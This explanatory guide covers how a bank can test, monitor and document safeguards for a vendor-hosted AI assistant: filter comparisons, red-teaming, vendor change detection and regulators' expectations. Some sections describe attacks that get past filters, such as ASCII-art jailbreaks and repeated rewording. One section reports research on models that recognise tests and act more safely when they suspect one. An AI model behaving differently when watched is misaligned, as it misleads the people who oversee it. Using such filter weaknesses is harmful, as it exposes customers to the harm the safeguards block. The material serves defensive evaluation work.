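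Some failures should rule out a release regardless of the other results. ADMITBench, the industrial framework by Misra and colleagues, enforces such a rule with five gates: record completeness, evidence, understanding of the hazard, permission to act and physical consequences. Only recommendations that pass all five get an overall score, a weighted average in which permission to act counts for 20%. Without the gates, a recommendation that got zero for permission to act and full marks for everything else would score 0.80.

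A recommendation without a score is left out of the model's average, and the report lists it as a failure along with every check it failed. If it scored zero instead, good recommendations elsewhere could offset it in the average. The bank could also leave customer data leaks and refunds above the limit unscored and list them as failures, while using percentages for investment advice and false positives. A rule that allows no leaks is easier to satisfy with fewer tests, so the bank also has to set a minimum number of tests.

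In the process that Pal and colleagues describe, a new version of the filter's policy that passes the tests is released in stages. A person reviews it first. It then runs in shadow mode, where the filter applies it to a sample of real messages without acting on the results. If that goes well, the filter starts using it to block messages in part of the traffic, and later in all of it. If something goes wrong, the previous version stays in place or is restored.

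When the new version disagrees with the old one in shadow mode, either version may be wrong, so each disagreement is worth reading. Pal and colleagues report that in production their filter blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and allows less than 2% of forbidden ones. They don't give the number of graded messages alongside these rates, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Their evaluation also leaves out attacks that build up over several messages and any actions the assistant takes before its final answer.

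### What independent comparisons of filters found

The bank can use published comparisons to choose which filters to test. Many of these comparisons come from companies that sell filters, and Waibl and colleagues point out that one of them puts the publisher's own products at the top of most categories. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models that they simply asked whether a message was harmful. None of the three researchers sells filters, and their project had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

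The test for ordinary requests used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless messages and was run five times. The table shows some of the results.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 11.0% | 0.0% |
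| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 25.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 0.0% |

With 300 harmless messages, a result of 0.0% is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.3%. This limit is slightly higher than 3/*n* because Waibl and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which is stricter. In a million conversations, a rate of 1.3% would mean 13,000 wrongly blocked customers. Real traffic would probably produce more errors than the test, because the test messages were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

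The averages also hide weaknesses that matter to a bank. OpenAI's filter caught 87% of messages about self-harm but only 46% of those that threatened someone's privacy and 38% of those involving manipulation, a category that includes fraud and scams. Each category had only 100 messages, so these figures could be off by about nine points.

The ranking was different for jailbreaks. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them but blocked 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and blocked 15.9% of those harmless requests. Specialised filters did best on prompt injection, where PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly blocked only 0.3%. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier comparison from the same project, found that general models did better than every specialised filter, but that no longer holds for ordinary requests or prompt injection. *Safety-Flag*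 (2026) likewise found that specialised filters raise fewer false alarms than general models but can miss more outside the categories they were made for.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested 13 filters, including some sold by large cloud hosts (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Localization*). It ran them at their default settings on 1,341 messages in Singlish, the local form of English, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The paper reports only F1 scores, so misses can't be separated from false positives. Averaged over the four languages, Google's Model Armor scored 69.5, Azure 66.2, OpenAI's filter 51.1 and Amazon Bedrock 21.5. Bedrock scored 66.5 in Singlish, but its average is low because it scored below 1 in both Chinese and Tamil, catching almost nothing in those two languages. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b again did well, with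 averages of about 82.

Chua and colleagues created some of the messages by searching for wordings that defeated particular filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. This biases the comparison against these three and in favour of Model Armor, which they did not target. But it can't explain Bedrock's low scores in Chinese and Tamil, because Bedrock scored much higher on the same messages in Singlish. Most filters also treated a Singlish expression about jumping onto the train tracks, used to express frustration, as a serious sign of self-harm. A customer annoyed about a fee might well use such an expression.

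Other tests produce different rankings. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, found that Azure's filter did worse than Bedrock and Model Armor, even when those two were at their lowest settings. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured false positive rates of 0.2% for Azure and 28% for Bedrock on queries based on the EU's AI Act. Qwen3Guard missed about 5% of harmful requests in the BELLS-O test, but it missed 46% across the datasets that Faulkner and colleagues used. Many of those datasets contain hidden instructions instead of openly harmful requests. The bank can use these comparisons to rule out a filter that can't handle its customers' languages, but it needs to test the remaining filters on its own messages to choose among them.

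### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set shows how many known attacks a safeguard stops, but a real attacker can keep rewording a request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the safeguard would stop about 99% of attacks in a test, yet an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better. Public test sets are also weak because a filter's makers may have trained it on the same attacks.

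Published results can also help attackers choose a method. Waibl and colleagues report that 17 of the 19 filters they tested on jailbreaks caught fewer than half of the requests written as ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form large letters.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes measuring how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. A red team, a group of people who play the attackers, tries to get forbidden requests answered, in any wording and any order. Its members should have at least the same means as the attackers the developer expects. The result is a curve for each member showing how many forbidden requests they got answered against the time they spent getting around the safeguards.

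To test the bank's assistant, two employees could spend a week trying to get investment advice or another customer's balance from it. If one gets investment advice after 20 minutes, the bank knows that a determined customer can do the same. If neither succeeds, the result is weaker evidence than 3,000 tests of ordinary traffic without a failure, because the bank cannot use two people's failure to calculate a limit on what a more skilled attacker could do.

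### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model behaves better because it has recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models can often detect evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the institute also examined two versions of Claude Opus. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two versions, the rate at which the models mentioned the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A deployer therefore can't rule out recognition by searching the model's answers for remarks about tests.

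AI models seem more likely to think they are being tested during artificial tests than during everyday conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal values which suggested that it thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations on the Claude website.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, 24% of its hazardous tasks ended unsafely, compared with 39% when it did not. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. But suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour, since models may take more care on obviously dangerous tasks, which may also look most like tests. In one case, a model suspected a test,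 guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a substance, and poured it. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

The bank can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real conversations with the names changed, and invented customers with plausible account histories instead of "Test User 1" with a balance of $1,000,000. Li and colleagues have published software that measures how easily models recognise a set of tests, which the bank could use to compare its test conversations with real ones. Recognition matters most for safeguards that depend on the model's behaviour, unlike the refund limit, which works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

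### What outside access permits and prevents

With ordinary API access, the bank can send any message and record the answers, but it can't switch off the vendor's classifiers to test the model alone, or find out whether the vendor treats its test account like every other account.

Contracts can prevent further testing. A vendor's terms may forbid customers from bypassing its safeguards, and its misuse monitoring may not be able to distinguish a red team from real attackers. If the vendor suspends the account, the bank loses access to its assistant and can't finish the test. The bank should read the terms before it starts, ask for written permission that describes the planned attacks, and test from a separate account. Many of its tests are unlikely to cause trouble. For example, persuading the assistant to recommend a bond fund breaks the bank's rules but probably none of the vendor's.

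*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. It would protect them from lawsuits over authorised safety testing and from losing their accounts. To qualify, testers would have to show that they had disclosed their rules of engagement, reported weaknesses responsibly, avoided taking or misusing sensitive information, and obeyed other laws.

Vendors could offer much of this without waiting for a law by publishing what kinds of testing they permit, providing a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate against researchers who find weaknesses. The proposal is mainly about researchers and auditors, so it is unclear whether it would cover a bank that tests its own service. Until a vendor or a law settles that question, the bank has to negotiate permission in its own contract.

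## Detecting and handling changes made by the vendor

A test result applies only to the system an organisation tested, and the vendor can change that system without changing the model's name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same, so a company that had tested GPT-4o the week before could not know whether its results still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that a safety claim about a hosted model is of little use later unless others can establish which configuration it was about.

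### What a fixed version number covers

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing model ID. A changed model gets a new ID. The guarantee does not cover the software around the model, including the safety classifiers, the router that directs requests and the logic that picks each word. It also does not cover aliases, which are short names that point to the newest dated version of some older models.

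| What can change | Does a fixed model ID prevent it? | How the bank can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, except under an alias | Its test set; model identity tests |
| Classifiers and their thresholds | No | Refusal rate; its test set |
| Fallback model | Only if the bank names the fallback too | Record of which model answered |
| Hosting: router, hardware, sampling | No | Its test set; complaints |
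| Terms of use | No | The vendor's notices |
| Availability | Only until the model retires | The vendor's notices; failed requests |

Hosting faults can do as much damage as a new model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

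Moving to a newer version can also bring new safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 never falls back to another model on biology questions, while Opus 5.5 hands some of them to Opus 5. A customer who upgrades therefore gets a different classifier as well as a different model.

OpenAI has offered a more detailed signal, a code called `system_fingerprint` that identifies the configuration behind each response. It advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Even the most stable, a version dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. An alarm based on this field would therefore go off constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated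 and omits it from its newer interface.

### What the vendor's interface reports

When one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the API returns 200, the status code for success. An engineer who watches only for errors would see a healthy service even if the classifiers refused every request. The refusal appears in the stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other stop reasons the bank should watch for, such as an answer being cut off at the length limit. A refusal usually comes with a category, but the category can be empty, and the wording of the explanation can change, so the bank's software should not rely on either.

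API customers have to set up the fallback in each request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can silently omit the setting. A bank customer may well press retry after the classifiers block a harmless question.

The bank can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models itself. Anthropic's choice can change. At launch, Anthropic sent Fable 5's blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it now sends those about biology to Opus 5 and those about hacking to Opus 4.8. The bank should therefore name a model it has tested. On Amazon Bedrock, the customer's software has to retry the request, and AWS offers a credit towards the cost.

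Each response names the model that answered and lists the attempts that led to it. The list matters because, after a fallback, Anthropic sends further messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No model refused these messages, so the responses carry no marker of a switch. If the bank's reports use the name of the model it requested, they will attribute Opus's answers to Fable 5.

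| Record for every request | Alert when |
|---|---|
| Stop reason and refusal category | The share of refusals leaves its usual range |
| Refusals, and answers from a fallback model | The gap between the two counts widens |
| Model requested and model that answered | A model the bank has not tested answers |
| Host and API version | Either changes without a planned release |
| Versions of the bank's prompt, filters and tools | A live version differs from the approved one |
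| Output filter blocks and handovers to staff | Either rate jumps although the bank changed nothing |

Suppose the classifiers usually refuse 20 of the bank's 10,000 daily conversations. If refusals are independent, a day with 35 or more will occur by chance less than once a year, so 35 is a reasonable level for an alert. The second row covers refusals that no fallback model handled. Anthropic's fallback responds only to classifier refusals, not to outages or rate limits, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal.

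The bank's tests need the same fallback settings as its live service. UK AISI's testing software lets the tester name the fallback models and records the category of any refusal that remains.

### Comparing samples of answers

These records can't reveal a change that the vendor has not noticed or does not report. Outsiders can look for one by comparing answers from before and after. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token (a word or part of a word). With that count as the measure of similarity, the distance between the old and new answers is:

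distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, the distance is close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how large the distance can get by chance.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or compressed to save memory. In summer 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

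*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the method weakens quickly when a provider mixes models. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the method did no better than chance. For smaller models, it detected the compressed version less than 20% of the time, even when that version produced every answer.

Token probabilities contain more information than text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method reached 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.670 in the same comparison and would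 cost $146 a year.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, most of which they could not confirm. Two of the companies they asked replied, but neither would give details. The researchers found no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those endpoints served a version of GPT-4o. A few months later, Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprint codes for that version, so the codes can probably change while the model's answers stay the same.

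Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team could reach returned token probabilities, and Cai and colleagues found that Anthropic returned none in March 2025. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues therefore uses only the text of the responses. The researchers look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Because of small variations in the hardware, the model still sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the words.

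Three identical answers to one such prompt prove little, since two equally likely words would produce them a quarter of the time. Five prompts would all give three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 times. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it detected eight changes across 53 endpoints. The company behind one of these changes had publicly announced that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

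A bank that uses a current Claude model can't run this test. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and that the October 2026 API version rejects the setting altogether. The bank can only compare ordinary sampled text, which is a less sensitive test.

### Resellers and substituted models

Checking which model is being served matters most when a deployer buys access through a reseller, because the reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It audited three of the services and found signs that some endpoints served a different model from the one they advertised.

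*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for a provider that uses a substitute model for only some answers. The tester runs the genuine model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in configuration shift all the answers together, so the test corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time.

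In one of the other three settings, the substitute was an older model from the same family, and the test never detected it. The method also requires the genuine model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers both by comparing a reseller's answers with a reference collected from an endpoint known to be genuine.

A dishonest provider can still recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Average results can also mislead. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found that hosts can rank differently by average loss of fidelity than by worst deviations. A processor that signs a statement of which model it ran would provide stronger proof, but the vendor has to install and offer it. Cai and colleagues found that using such a processor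 reduced total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once.

For a bank that buys directly from its vendor, a larger problem with all these methods is that they measure whether the model has changed, while the bank mostly needs to know whether its safeguards have changed. A stricter cybersecurity classifier would not change the answer to "x", but a harmless hardware upgrade might set off an alarm. Identity tests are a cheap way for the bank to decide when to investigate, but only its own test set can show whether customers are affected.

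### Twelve new failures and three new passes

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 prompts before and after a vendor's update. Of these, 985 give the same result both times, 12 that passed now fail, and 3 that failed now pass. The 985 unchanged results say nothing about the direction of the change, so the test uses only the other 15. If the update made no difference, each of those was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is:

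(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 = 0.0176

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided improvement, gives *p* ≈ 0.035.

Using the same prompts before and after the change makes the comparison much more sensitive. If 17 prompts failed both times, the totals are 20 failures before and 29 after. A standard test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give a *p* of about 0.2.

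The result is reasonable evidence that the assistant now does worse on these prompts. The estimated increase is nine failures per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about one to 17. This doesn't mean there is a 96.5% chance that something changed. The result also doesn't identify the cause, which could be the model, a classifier, the bank's own software or the grader. Someone should read all 12 failures, because *p* doesn't measure harm, and one leaked account number matters more than 11 clumsy remarks about bond funds.

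The coin-toss assumption can fail if engineers adjusted the assistant until a test run looked good and then kept that run as the baseline. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that identical prompts can pass on one run and fail on the next, so some of the baseline's passes were luck. The next run will show more new failures than new passes even if nothing has changed. The bank should run the baseline again after it has finished adjusting the assistant.

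To check whether the grader has changed, the bank can keep a few hundred old answers graded by people and rerun the grader on them each time. Those answers never change, so any change in the verdicts must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses fixed answers to separate changes in the grader from changes in the system.

Repeated testing creates false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. In *Who Drifted*, a repeatedly checked monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

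The bank could require *p* below 0.001, which reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But then at least 14 of 15 changed results would have to be new failures, and the bank would miss many real declines. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for continuous monitoring, where a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

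*Who Drifted* recommends tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. In a simple version, the bank starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every new failure and by 0.5 for every new pass. If nothing has changed, the two are equally likely and the score's expected value stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches the alarm threshold of 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Twelve failures and three passes bring the score to 16.2, and a thirteenth failure would raise it to 24.3 and trigger the alarm. The bank needs a separate baseline run for each comparison, because reusing one would carry the same chance variation from week to week.

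### When to test again

The bank needs both quick and full tests. A quick test reruns perhaps 300 cases, including past failures, and takes about an hour. It will reveal a broken safeguard, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, because the difference is only about three cases. A full test runs the whole test set and also has people try to break the safeguards.

| Change | What the bank does |
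|---|---|
| New model version, new fallback model or fine-tuning | Full tests before release |
| New tool or wider access to data | Full tests before release |
| Edit to the system prompt, filter policy or threshold | Quick rerun, plus full tests of every rule the edit could affect |
| Vendor updates a classifier | Quick rerun the same day; full tests if results worsen |
| Unexplained alarm | Repeat the test; full tests if the alarm recurs |
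| New terms of use | Legal review before they take effect |
| An untested model answers customers | Suspend that route until it passes full tests |
| Confirmed data leak or refund above the limit | Suspend the function immediately |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar rule, under which tests rerun automatically after a change to the model version, the prompt template, the document search or a large part of the documents. The bank also needs to run tests on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reruns all its tests daily, so that it can detect a change within 24 hours. When a test starts to fail, the system drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review. The bank would have to check the new prompt on its held-back test cases.

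The bank's own changes can also affect behaviour unrelated to their purpose. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model, training it further on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for their test to detect. If the bank fine-tunes a model on questions about fees, it therefore also has to retest the rule on investment advice.

Even a small edit by the bank can trigger a vendor's classifier. Suppose an engineer adds a "reasoning" field to the refund tool so that staff can see the assistant's reason for each refund. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of requests being refused as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and these refusals get no fallback. Refund requests could start to fail even though the engineer changed no safeguard. The bank should avoid making its own changes on the day of a vendor's update, because it could not tell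 whether its change or the vendor's had caused a new failure.

### Continuity and notice

Vendors eventually retire every fixed model version. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates. DigitalOcean, another cloud host, gives 14 days' notice.

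With 60 days, the bank could spend 25 on tests and 10 on a staged release, leaving 25 when it could still return to the old model. With 14 days, it would have to shorten the tests and give up the chance to return, unless it had already tested a replacement.

Notice periods for retirement don't cover sudden withdrawals such as the suspension of Fable 5 in June. The bank therefore needs a second model that has passed the full tests with its own version of the system prompt. Another Anthropic model would probably have been enough in June, but it would not help if Anthropic's whole service failed or the company closed the bank's account. A model from another vendor covers those cases but requires a second contract and a second set of tests. The bank should repeat those tests whenever it changes its rules or tools, and send the second model a little real traffic to check that the connection works.

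The contract should require the vendor to tell the bank when a model will be retired on the host the bank uses, and to announce new terms early enough for the bank to leave before they apply. The vendor should also have to report the date of each classifier update once every host has it. The bank should ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if a change makes the service fail the bank's tests.

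The bank can roll back its own prompts, filters and tools within minutes if it keeps the previous approved versions as a set. It can return to an earlier model only while the vendor still offers it, and it can't roll back a vendor's classifier. If an updated classifier starts blocking ordinary questions about fees, the bank has to switch to its second model or pass customers to staff until the vendor fixes it.

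## What regulators expect regulated organisations to show

The bank's location determines how much of its testing it must show a regulator. In the European Union, a statute sets duties for deployers, and authorities can fine deployers that neglect them. Bank supervisors in the United States, Singapore and Canada rely mainly on guidance, which describes good practice without creating an offence. A supervisor that finds a bank's controls weak can still act under its general powers, and the guidance indicates what the supervisor will examine.

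All of these regimes hold the bank responsible for an assistant that runs on a vendor's model. They differ most on what the bank should do when the vendor withholds relevant facts.

### US guidance that leaves out language models

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the main US guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

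This exclusion applies to the language model in the bank's assistant, which is generative. The guidance also excludes the assistant's $50 refund limit, because it is a fixed rule with no statistics behind it. But the guidance arguably covers a small classifier that only scores each message, since that is a statistical method that turns data into a number. The bank could therefore have more official guidance on this filter than on the language model. Buying the classifier instead of building it would make no difference, because the guidance also covers vendors' products.

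The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that suited language models badly, but that leaving nothing in its place is dangerous. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking detailed questions about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches during routine examinations.

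### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, partly fills the gap. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI in general, not for machines more intelligent than people. The framework covers ordinary banking uses such as payments, credit decisions and customer service, including an assistant that explains a $35 fee.

The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework still gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider.

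The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The assurance pillar covers evidence that the bank's controls continue to work. The table lists its four components, with examples of what the bank could show for its assistant. The examples do not come from the OCC.

| Component of the assurance pillar | What the bank could show |
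|---|---|
| Testing | Failure rates for each rule, with the number of tests and the date |
| Documentation and auditability | The system prompt, filter policy and settings that were live on any given day |
| Third-party and vendor risk | What the bank asked its vendor, what the vendor answered, and what the bank did about the gaps |
| Internal audit and independent challenge | A review by staff who did not build the assistant, including the faults they found |

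Regulators expect organisations to show that their controls keep working after launch. Morrison Foerster note that a bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks when it relies on a vendor's model or on one that changes continuously.

The amount of testing can also depend on how serious a failure would be. The bank might run 3,000 conversations to look for leaks of customer data but only a few dozen to check that the assistant gives the right opening hours. This follows from the framework's overarching principle that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

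State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own guide in September 2026. The guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). If the imaginary bank has a state charter, its examiners are more likely to use this guide than the OCC's framework.

Neither document makes a missing test report a violation. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) also reports that in August the two agencies raised the threshold for calling a practice "unsafe or unsound" and for issuing "matters requiring attention", which are formal instructions to fix a problem. But the bank's other legal duties remain the same. If the assistant misstates a fee, consumer protection law applies to the answer as it would to a printed leaflet.

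### How regulators sort uses by risk

Most of these regimes call for more proof where an AI system could do more harm, so the bank first has to decide how risky its assistant is. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may base this on the possible consequences of a failure, how much the system can do by itself and how closely people supervise it. Morrison Foerster's summary also lists how sensitive the data are and whether an error can be reversed. Singapore's draft guidelines used the impact of the AI, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it.

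The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses, and most of its duties for deployers apply only to those. The table applies both methods to things a bank's assistant might do. The middle column is only a plausible assessment, because the OCC leaves the classification to each bank.

| What the assistant does | Risk judged by consequences | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explains published fees | Low; staff can correct a wrong answer | Not high-risk |
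| Drafts letters that staff check and send | Low; a person reads every letter | Not high-risk |
| Refunds up to $50 without approval | Medium; it moves money by itself, but fixed limits cap the loss | Not high-risk |
| Assesses whether a customer can repay a loan | High; an error can deny someone credit | High-risk |

A list lets the bank look up credit assessment and know that it is high-risk, without having to defend its own judgement to an examiner. But a list does not account for details that matter. If the bank raised the assistant's refund limit from $50 to $50,000, the assistant would become far more dangerous, but its status under the AI Act would stay the same.

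A bank that judges consequences for itself can take the refund limit into account, but it also has a reason to choose the lower tier, because that means less work. An examiner can test the choice by asking what would happen if every safeguard inside the model failed at once. For refunds, the bank can point to the $2,000 daily limit. It has no such limit for investment advice, so a low tier would be hard to justify for an assistant that discusses funds with customers.

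The classification also goes out of date. The OCC's framework envisages a new assessment whenever the use changes materially. If an engineer gives the assistant a tool for changing a customer's address, a fraudster could use it to redirect a new bank card, a risk the engineer may overlook. The bank can catch such risks by requiring a new risk assessment before anyone connects a new tool.

### Vendors that do not answer questions

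The US agencies do not expect banks to inspect the inner workings of a vendor's model, so a bank has to decide how much missing information it can accept. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace the 2023 version. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

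The proposal would make it easier for a bank to work with a vendor that discloses little. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal acknowledges that some vendors, particularly young financial technology companies, may not be able to share everything a bank requests, and the bank may decide that other factors make up for this. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and the guidance would remain non-binding. The bank would still be liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking activities.

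The agencies would give the closest attention to "higher-risk" relationships, which Morrison Foerster summarises as those whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. That wording fits an outage, such as a payment processor failing, better than it fits a language model's errors. A model can answer every message promptly while giving one customer another's balance, and nobody would ordinarily call that a disruption.

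The proposal does not say in detail what should compensate for missing information. The OCC's *Third-Party Relationships* (2020), an FAQ that the 2023 guidance replaced, was more specific. It said that when a vendor of a critical service did not supply all the information a bank wanted, the bank should find another way to analyse the vendor, add its own controls and prepare for interruptions. Management should decide whether the vendor was still the best available despite the gaps, and record its attempts to get the information.

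Those steps apply quite well to a language model. Suppose the vendor refuses to disclose how often its classifiers block harmless questions about bank fees. The bank records the question and the refusal, measures the rate itself and keeps a second model ready. It then writes down why it chose the vendor anyway, for example because no competitor disclosed the figure either. Although the text no longer has official status, an examiner who received this file would find it hard to argue that the bank had ignored the problem.

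### Singapore and compensatory testing

Singapore has gone further than the United States in setting expectations for banks that use generative AI. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS mainly expects institutions to assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and manage risks from third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of it.

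Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). The 2027 sections cover oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 sections cover controls over an AI system's life cycle and the institution's capability (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). A board must therefore be able to explain who is responsible for the assistant a year before the bank must show all its controls. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

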